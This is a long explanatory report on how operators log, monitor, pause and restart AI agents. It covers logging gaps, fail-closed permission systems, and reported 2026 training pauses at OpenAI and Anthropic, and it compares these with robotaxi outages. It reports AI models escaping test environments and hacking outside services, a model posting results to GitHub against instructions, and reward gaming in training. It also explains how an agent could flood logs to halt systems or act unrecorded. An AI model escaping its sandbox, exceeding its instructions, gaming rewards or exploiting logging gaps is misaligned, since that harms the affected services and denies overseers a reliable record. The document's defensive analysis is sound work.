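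On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and want operators to confirm that logging works before agents restart.

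### The Windows setting that halts the computer

Windows has an optional setting that halts the whole computer if it cannot write an event to its security log. Microsoft added it to meet older certification rules, including the Common Criteria, which required a system to prevent any event that it should log but cannot.

Tenable's *Audit* explains that to recover from the halt, an administrator has to log on, clear the log and reset the option. Until then nobody else can log on, even if the log has space again. Windows then records the recovery in an event that, according to EventSentry's *Event ID*, includes the warning that "some auditable activity might not have been recorded", so anyone who reads the log later can see that it may be incomplete.

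An attacker can exploit this setting by generating enough security events to fill the log, which halts the computer. According to Microsoft Learn, the danger is greatest when administrators have also set Windows never to overwrite old events, because the log then stays full until someone clears it. The setting is off by default, and a security checklist published by Tenable recommends leaving it off.

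The setting that halts Windows when it cannot write to the log has also failed when needed. Microsoft documented a bug in which a full disk stopped Windows from writing to the log but did not halt the computer. Windows treated a full disk and a full log as different events, and only a full log triggered the halt. Administrators who had tested the setting with a full log could have missed the bug, so tests of a shutdown rule should cover each way logging can fail.

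An AI agent could fill a log much faster than most employees could. This would halt everyone's work on a system that stops when its log is full, or let the agent act unrecorded on one that continues without logging. Limiting how many records each agent can produce and reserving storage for the others reduces both risks.

### Refusing only the consequential actions

A permission system can also respond to a logging failure by restricting only some actions. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes this design for AegisAgent, a software project that checks an agent's requests to use tools. When the queue of events waiting to be logged is full, AegisAgent refuses any action that is high-risk or would change something, but it still evaluates low-risk reads as usual. It checks the queue before writing anything to its database.

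AegisAgent is stricter when the database itself fails. If it reaches a decision but cannot save the record, it returns an error, which the agent treats as a refusal, even if the request was only to read data. That copy of AegisAgent also reports that it is unhealthy, so other software sends new requests elsewhere. The guide, which is the project's own documentation, cites automated tests for these rules but gives no results from real outages.

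This approach gives an attacker less reason to flood the log than the Windows halt does, because people can still read files and the machine stays on. It also keeps the most damaging actions from going unrecorded. Its weakness is that it assumes reading does little harm. The Copilot fault involved only reads, and a hospital may need to know everyone who opened a patient's file. A sensible version would therefore let an agent read a project's source code during a logging failure, but not passwords, medical records or other confidential data.

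Unrecorded reads also weaken checks for a series of actions, such as reading a password file and then connecting to an outside server. If the read happens during the gap, the monitor has a record of only the connection.

The system should also let an agent finish or reverse a step it has already begun, such as a half-completed database move. A small local log is usually enough to record the few commands needed to reach a safe stopping point.

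### What complete logging costs

Recording everything in several places would protect best against gaps, but the volume of data can be very large. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that a bank using agents to check new clients, for example, would find it impractical to keep and process every model request, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. Some of the data would also belong to other companies that do not share it.

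Most of this volume probably comes from the text the model reads, not from the record of its actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 model requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of context, or about 400 kilobytes of text. Saving every request in full would take about 400 megabytes a day for one agent and 4 terabytes a day for 10,000 agents. If each request leads to one action and each action record takes 1 kilobyte, the action records for all 10,000 agents would take only 10 gigabytes a day.

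Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring for high-stakes agents and less detailed monitoring for others. They point to network security, where companies often record a sample of traffic, such as one packet (a small unit of data) in every 1,000. Sampling works well for attacks that involve many similar events. If a company records one packet in 1,000, it has about a 63% chance of recording at least one packet from an attack that sends 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance of recording a fraudulent payment sent in a single packet.

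Sampling also hides gaps, because most records are supposed to be missing. A company can avoid this by keeping a short, numbered record of every action and saving the full context only for a sample or for risky actions. The company would still know that an action took place, even if it could not see everything the model had read beforehand.

Prices and storage periods also affect which records are available. Microsoft charges by usage for audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications and keeps them for 180 days. If a company discovers a problem 200 days later, the records may have expired even though logging never failed. Companies that are legally required to keep logs, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, have less freedom to save money by limiting their logs.

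### After a gap

The first task after a gap is to establish when it began and ended. The last complete heartbeat before the gap and the first one after it give the outer limits. The end can be uncertain. Microsoft's notice about its September 2024 gap gave 19 September as the last day, but the workaround introduced around then was only partly effective. An investigator who is unsure should use the longer period.

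The company should then treat the whole period as unmonitored and not take a lack of suspicious records as reassurance. Business Insider reported no evidence of attacks stemming from Microsoft's log loss, but the missing records were one place such evidence would have appeared.

A made-up example shows how much missing records weaken the evidence from a clean log. Suppose intruders get in during 1% of two-week periods, and a complete log would reveal 80% of those intrusions and never raise a false alarm. If a complete log shows nothing suspicious, the chance of an intrusion falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If enough records are missing that the log would reveal only 40% of intrusions, a log that shows nothing suspicious lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. With no log at all, the chance stays at 1%.

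Next, the company should review the effects of whatever the agent might have done. Many changes leave traces outside the log, including:

- earlier versions of files, which show what changed and often when
- bank and payment records
- sent emails and messages held by their recipients
- new user accounts, permissions and scheduled tasks, which could give someone continued access

This review can also correct counters that relied on the log, using the reconciliation described earlier. Investigators should save a copy of the affected systems before anyone repairs or restarts them. The October practices include this advice and also apply it to the weights (trained parameters) of the model involved, as far as an investigation needs them.

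Reading a file often leaves no trace, so the company has to consider what the agent could have read. If the agent had access to a password or secret key during the gap, someone may now have a copy. Replacing all of these credentials can be expensive and may break programs that still use the old ones. A credential is most worth replacing if it works from outside the monitored system, gives access to something valuable and will not expire soon. Replacing credentials does not recover data that was already copied, so the company may also have to assume that some confidential files have leaked.

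After a gap, an operator may be unable to tell whether there was a control incident, a near-miss or neither, and should record that uncertainty instead of choosing the most convenient answer. The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident.

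The log itself should contain an entry that records when the gap started and ended, what caused it, what investigators checked and what they could not establish. Everyone who relies on the log should be able to see that entry, including analysts who cannot open an administrator's private notices. It might read, "14:00 to 14:10, payments checked against the bank, file reads unknown." Without it, someone reading the log a year later could reasonably conclude that the agent did nothing for those ten minutes.

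## Who may restart, and on what evidence: AI laboratory pauses and the Microsoft 365 outage of 2026

After a company has repaired a fault and reviewed the period it missed, it must still decide when its AI systems may act again. That depends on whether the software works, whether the repair dealt with the real cause, what happened to unfinished work, and whether old permissions still apply. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions about their own models in 2026, and in November a day-long Microsoft outage raised the same questions for ordinary office work, from court filings to council payments.

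The laboratories paused because they had lost confidence in the safeguards after their models did things the safeguards should have prevented. Lost monitoring records did not cause the pauses, but the laboratories' experience is still relevant to that problem, because operators of a monitor that has lost its records also need to decide what evidence would justify trusting it again.

### What stopped and what kept running

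Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It practises in software set-ups called environments, where it can often run code and use tools, so it can do real damage before its developer releases it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

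OpenAI described an earlier pause in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and its response to the Hugging Face attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming | Who decided |
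|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, before 20 July | Internal use of the model | Work on its training and safeguards | Not stated | None announced beforehand; limited access returned after tests of new safeguards | OpenAI, nobody named |
| OpenAI's RL training, summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | Not fully stated | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI, nobody named |
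| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The run itself | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI, nobody named |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Training, evaluation and internal work with tools | Attempts by AI agents to find security flaws | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI, nobody named |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | RL on unreleased models in those environments | RL in other environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, with manual review for some environments | Anthropic, nobody named |

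The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed that day.

Reports disagree about when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, says OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. By OpenAI's count of 11 days, the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, which doesn't fit the count either and may be a misprint for 20 September.

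Anthropic also paused outside companies' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic asked its outside evaluators to commit to practices that include checking, before every evaluation, that the test environment is properly sealed.

### Testing a repair against old failures

OpenAI's long-horizon model can work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes went beyond what a task allowed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

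OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

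This is useful evidence that the repair worked on known problems, but OpenAI does not give the number of tasks or the share of actions caught. The model's behavior also varies between runs, so a repeated task may go well because the model happened not to misbehave. Repeating old failures also cannot show how the safeguards will handle a new one. OpenAI reduced this risk by restoring only limited access and continuing to monitor it. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

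Anthropic faced a similar problem in February, when it saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards in a training run for Claude Mythos Preview. It returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training. It also changed the training environments, because the restored model could otherwise have learned the same behaviour again.

### Restarting one workload at a time

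After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then individually examined workloads such as training runs and evaluations. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Many of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first, which makes sense because that work can provide evidence on whether the rest should resume.

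OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It does not publish a score or other threshold that the run had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it required.

OpenAI did publish tests of Astra itself. In one set, it gave models very difficult cybersecurity tasks and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging for Astra, but the resumed run was meant to produce later versions, which might behave differently.

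In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, which means the August measures had not closed every route out of OpenAI's research environments. The incident doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, because the published accounts don't establish that the same run was involved.

Anthropic also reopened its RL environments at different times. By 31 August, most RL had resumed with a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape an environment. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

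Anthropic had used a stricter version of this approach in April. Its environments were multiplying faster than it could check them, so for about a month it froze all changes to those used in production. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and required each fixed environment to pass a new certification before another training run could use it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

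### Looking for new failures before restarting

OpenAI said it would end the September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed.

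Searching for new flaws is a better test than repeating past failures because it can uncover problems that have not yet caused an incident. But finding several flaws doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist.

OpenAI resumed training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so it did not rely only on finding every flaw. This conservative state limits the harm a model could do if the monitoring failed again.

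Outside checks of OpenAI's repairs are limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI published its account of the September testing on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

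In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour it had missed. An audit used to justify restarting a model should test for the failure that caused the pause.

### Who can stop and who can restart

The two companies' accounts do not say who ended each pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders normally makes recommendations about safeguards for advanced models, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who can approve a restart are therefore also responsible for the consequences of delay.

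OpenAI gives more people responsibility for pausing an activity. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI does not describe an equally specific rule for lifting such a pause. A sensible rule would require evidence that the problem is gone, and would involve someone who would not lose money or miss a deadline if the pause continued. Otherwise, the company could restart to meet a commercial deadline even though 30 minutes of investigation had not resolved the issue.

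Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing AI development means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than setting a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument but notes that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time. A fixed delay is easier for outsiders to check, but it can end before the repair is ready or hold up work after the repair is done.

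In November, Anthropic set a minimum length for its pause and a condition for extending it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial training stage that gives a model its basic capabilities) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, though Amodei wants federal law to require outside testing and to give independent assessors access inside AI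 companies.

### Hamilton keeps its online counters closed

The repair and the restart were more clearly separate in the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, because different organisations controlled them. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column in Eurasia Review, reports that the outage lasted about 24 hours, based on Microsoft's incident timeline. A hidden software problem surfaced when network traffic changed and some gateways had less capacity than usual. It disrupted Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and other services that relied on it. Microsoft attributed the outage to a technical fault, and neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent caused it.

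On 13 November, residents of Hamilton, New Zealand, could not pay city council bills online or submit some applications, though they could still pay at the council's physical counter. The council kept its online counters closed over the weekend even as Microsoft restored service. It reopened them one by one after checks, and all were operating by the afternoon of Monday 16 November.

Microsoft could tell when its own servers were working but not whether a particular payment had reached the council's accounts, so the council had good reason to make its own decision. Eurasia Review does not report what the council checked or whether it found errors, so we can't tell whether the extra closure prevented any harm.

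Other organisations needed different responses. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. In England, NHS Supply Chain reported delays to incoming orders and some patient referral forms, but its warehouses and transport kept working, suppliers could use a portal, and staff could telephone customers. A court can extend a deadline with little risk of repeating a transaction, but a supplier that loses track of an order has to find out whether it already exists.

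### One purchase order, sent twice

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders 200 boxes of gloves for $3,000. The supplier accepts the order, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's saved record still reads "awaiting confirmation". If the agent sends the order again without checking, the hospital gets 400 boxes and a bill for $6,000.

This is a blind retry. The agent received no reply and doesn't know whether the supplier received the order. Refusing to retry could also cause harm, because the hospital would be left without gloves if the order never reached the supplier.

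A unique request identifier lets the agent retry safely in most cases:

1. Before sending the order, the agent creates an identifier, such as PO-7731, and saves it with the order's details.
2. The agent sends the identifier with the order.
3. The supplier's software saves the order and identifier together, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other.
4. If no reply arrives, the agent sends the same order with the same identifier. The supplier's software recognises PO-7731 and returns the original confirmation instead of creating another order.

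Programmers call a request idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as sending it once. The identifier only helps if the agent still has it. An agent that loses its state and retries with a new identifier will place a second order. The supplier also has to keep identifiers long enough. If its software deletes them after 12 hours and the outage lasts 24, the software will treat the retry as a new order.

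Reconciliation covers some of the cases that identifiers miss. Before retrying, the agent or an employee looks for the order in the supplier's records. This also helps if someone at the hospital phoned the supplier during the outage.

| What happened during the outage | Blind retry | Retry with the same identifier | Check the supplier's records first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order never arrived | One order | One order | One order |
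| The order arrived, but the confirmation did not | Two orders | One order | One order |
| The order never arrived, and an employee placed it by telephone | Two orders | Two orders, because the telephone order has no matching identifier | One order |

An order still waiting in a queue would be missing from the records, so the agent would send a second one. Using both methods avoids this because the supplier can reject the duplicate when the delayed order arrives. If the supplier supports neither method, a person should confirm what happened before the agent spends more money.

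Eurasia Review suggests that organisations test how an agent recovers from an outage before buying it. The seller simulates a hospital order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation. An employee then verifies the order through another channel, and the seller restores the agent's connection. The agent passes if the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised purchase. The test should also confirm that staff can remove the agent's permission to spend during an outage while still letting it read records and prepare drafts. This must work without the failed login service.

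Outdated work can also build up inside a system during a deliberate pause. In an incident write-up on its status site, OpenAI describes a protective circuit breaker that paused some changes to how it allocated computing capacity. Automated systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all ran at once and temporarily took several of the programs that run OpenAI's models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. Spreading out the changes would have reduced the sudden loss of capacity, but some might still have been wrong. The system also needed to check each change against current conditions, or discard it and calculate a new one.

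### Approvals that expire when the facts change

Even an order that has definitely not gone through may no longer be appropriate. The manager may have approved it when the hospital had only a day's supply of gloves, and a delivery may have arrived since. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a permission system that ties each approval to the facts behind it.

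Their main example is an insurance agent that can approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The original approval was valid, but using it now would bypass the senior reviewer.

The proposed system works as follows:

1. It records the facts, rules and authority that supported the approval, including the $4,800 estimate and the $5,000 limit.
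2. When new information arrives, it checks whether any of these has changed. An unrelated change, such as a new telephone number, leaves the approval in force.
3. If a relevant fact has changed, the system cancels permission to use the old approval and evaluates the payment again. Here it sends the claim to a senior reviewer.
4. Immediately before payment, it checks once more that the permission is current. No new information can enter the record between this check and the moment the payment is sent.

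A cancelled permission stays cancelled even if the estimate later returns to $4,800. The system has to make a new decision, because the change may have revealed something important about the claim. This approach discards fewer approvals than Claude Code, which drops all of a session's approvals when it ends, but it requires a much more detailed record.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 cases they had scripted, 27 with failures and 15 without. They compared their system with one that checked an action once and never reconsidered it.

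| Result | Single check | Approval tied to facts |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before they ran | 0 | 14 |
| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |

The remaining action had been sent but had not taken full effect when the relevant fact changed, so the system could not hold the action and arranged to compensate for it instead. In practice this might mean recovering a payment, which is not always possible.

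The comparison is weak evidence of how much better the system is than existing products, because the single-check system could not find any later change and was certain to miss all 15. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a system that only applied the current rules before each action could catch many of the same cases. They also wrote both the cases and the rules. Two of the four authors list runctrl.ai email addresses, which suggests a commercial interest in this type of control.

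Even in these favourable conditions, the share of actions sent to a person rose from about 12% to 33%, which is a practical concern. If reviewers approve most requests by habit, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests they might, some of the extra requests will provide little protection. Tracking only relevant facts helps limit the number of requests. In a separate test with many irrelevant changes, a version that reacted to every change made 74 repeat decisions, while the version that tracked only relevant facts made none.

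The system also depends on new information reaching its record. Suppose the $7,200 estimate arrives by email while the claims system is offline. When the system restarts, its record still contains $4,800, so the old approval appears valid. The insurer needs to load the missed updates before the agent resumes payments. If the insurer can't tell whether an update is missing, it can let the agent prepare the payment but ask the claims department to confirm the amount before any money is sent.

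## Driverless cars: when stopping or asking a person creates the danger

A driverless car can create danger by stopping, pulling over or asking a person what to do, even though these seem like cautious choices. An insurance payment can usually wait while someone confirms the amount, but a car waiting for an answer takes up part of a road and may have an ambulance behind it. In San Francisco in 2025, driverless taxis blocked streets while they waited for answers, and in 2023 one pulled over with an injured woman underneath it.

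### Waymo's cars wait for an answer

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it can request guidance from a remote operator.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

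Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. During a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the software sometimes requested confirmation from an operator first. Waymo had added this step as a precaution when its service was new, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. In this one, so many requests arrived together that operators fell behind, and some cars stood in the street until an operator replied.

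The requests began to surge at about 5 pm. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and began returning them to their depots in groups. Service resumed the next day, except in the few areas that still had no power.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stuck for two minutes or more, but Waymo's underlying figure counts stops, so one car may account for several. In nearly all cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but in about 60 cases someone had to come and move it.

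According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge of requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, which made it harder for them to get the cars moved. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The full effect is uncertain, partly because the dark traffic signals would have caused congestion even without driverless cars. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that local records cannot fully show how the cars affected emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars.

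### Why a rule for single faults failed

Asking for confirmation causes little delay when one traffic signal fails, because only a few cars pass it and an operator can answer each in turn. A company can base its number of operators on how often its cars need help on average, but this works only if the cars need help for unrelated reasons.

In March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the US. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, about 30 cars need help at any moment, and the number will almost never exceed 70. Suppose instead that a single cause makes all the cars need help at the same time, 1% of the time. The average is still 30, but when this happens, even if all 70 operators are on duty and each helps one car, 2,930 cars have to wait.

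A power cut in one city affects only part of a national fleet, so the real shortage was smaller. But neither a test with one dark signal nor a small power cut would have revealed the shortage, and each earlier success made the rule look more reliable than it was.

Waiting cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, points out that this happened with some robotaxis in San Francisco, so operators might have needed to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

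Waymo's account does not give the number of mistakes operators prevented. If operators almost always confirmed the software's plan, the check added delay but little safety, as permission prompts can for programmers who approve nearly everything. Removing the check would be more dangerous if operators often corrected the plan.

### Reducing the number of questions

Waymo responded by updating its software to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross intersections with dark traffic signals more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March, its representatives said that staffing for major incidents had improved but would not say how many people they had added.

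Reducing the number of questions is probably a better remedy than only hiring more operators, because a company with enough operators for its worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. The update loosens a safeguard, but a known power cut explains why a signal is dark, and the software already has a rule for crossing it. The update still depends on news of the power cut reaching the car, and the same disaster may disrupt mobile networks. The software could partly make up for this by treating several dark signals in a row as evidence of a power cut.

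Designers can also choose where a car waits. A car that expects to need confirmation at the next junction could pull over before it gets there. The company could also stop sending cars into an area once replies to confirmation requests take longer than, say, 30 seconds. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, when many cars were already in traffic.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that the outage shows remote assistance needs to be regulated. California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line where emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The phone line should keep a dispatcher from having to wait 53 minutes again, but it does not address a car's own requests for help.

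### When the connection fails

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" and knew of no injuries. Some passengers got out by themselves. Others were afraid to, because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

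*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. It also reports that several other vehicles crashed into the back of stopped ones and that some passengers waited nearly two hours for rescue. The commentary is not an official investigation, and Baidu had not explained the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April.

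If the commentary is right, the cars failed closed as Baidu had designed them to, which was dangerous on a fast road. Requesting remote help could not have solved the problem, because the request needed the connection that had failed.

Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the incident, according to unnamed people quoted by The Straits Times, and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations were in force again. A proposed mandatory standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance safely by itself. This requirement would cover the kinds of failure seen in both Wuhan and San Francisco, since a reply that arrives too late is also a failure of remote assistance.

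Waiting can also make a car harder to move. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood still so long that their batteries ran out.

### Cruise pulls over after a collision

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. It filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

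Exponent concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's position probably could not have avoided the pedestrian either. The more avoidable harm came in the next nine seconds:

1. Just before impact, the software lost reliable track of the pedestrian. She was lying on the road, and the laser sensors that supply the collision software could detect only her raised leg.
2. The software detected the impact but used the poor tracking data to work out where it had happened. It wrongly placed her at the side of the car.
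3. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose to pull over to the outermost lane.
4. The car braked to a halt, stayed there for less than a tenth of a second, and began moving again 1.8 seconds after hitting her. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.
5. At 5.8 seconds, the software registered a mismatch between the rotation of one rear wheel and the others. It treated this as a fault and ordered an immediate stop, which the car completed 3 seconds later.

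The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to pull over. Its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop. A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

Exponent found no sign that broken equipment or a software malfunction had contributed. The software had a plausible but wrong value, as a spending counter does after resetting to zero. Cruise paid for the analysis and supplied much of the data, which is a reason for caution. But Exponent also concluded, unfavorably to Cruise, that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

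California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

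### Safe actions that need information

Pulling over takes a car out of traffic, which protects its passengers and other drivers. To do it safely, the software must correctly determine where the edge of the road is and whether anyone is in the way or under the car, and Cruise's software got both wrong.

Cruise had a scale of restrictions for equipment faults. It called these restrictions "degraded states", and a car was in one when it had at least one "latched" failure.

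| State | Problem | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keep working and arrange maintenance |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over at a safe place |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from junctions and other dangerous places |
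| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The scale is sensible for broken equipment, because the planned response becomes simpler as the car loses abilities. In states 3 to 5, staff had to collect the car before it could work again. But the car was in none of these states when it hit the pedestrian. Its equipment worked but its information about her was wrong, so nothing on the scale stopped it from attempting a complicated manoeuvre. The wheel mismatch, which probably came from dragging her, eventually triggered a simpler response.

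A designer could make the software check whether it has the information each response requires. If it cannot tell whether a person is beside the car or in front of it, it should choose a response that is acceptable in both cases. After a collision with a pedestrian, that usually means staying still until someone has looked under the car. This is a latch with a manual reset, and resetting one crashed car would not have overwhelmed the people responsible for doing it.

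The same latch would be a poor response to a dark traffic signal or a lost connection, because a stationary car may be the main danger. The right response depends on how much information the software has. Waymo's cars often had enough to cross a dark signal without help, but Cruise's car did not have enough to move safely. A rule that a car must always stop, or always clear the road, would be wrong in one of these cases.

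### Where software agents are different

A single fault can also make many AI agents ask questions at once. If a faulty update deletes the approvals for 500 agents, they may all ask for new ones within minutes, and the few people answering may fall behind or approve without reading. Grouping requests by cause would help. An engineer could confirm once that a payment ledger is down and let every affected agent keep reading data but not spend money. Similarly, a Waymo operator could confirm a power cut for a whole district, leaving only unusual junctions for individual review.

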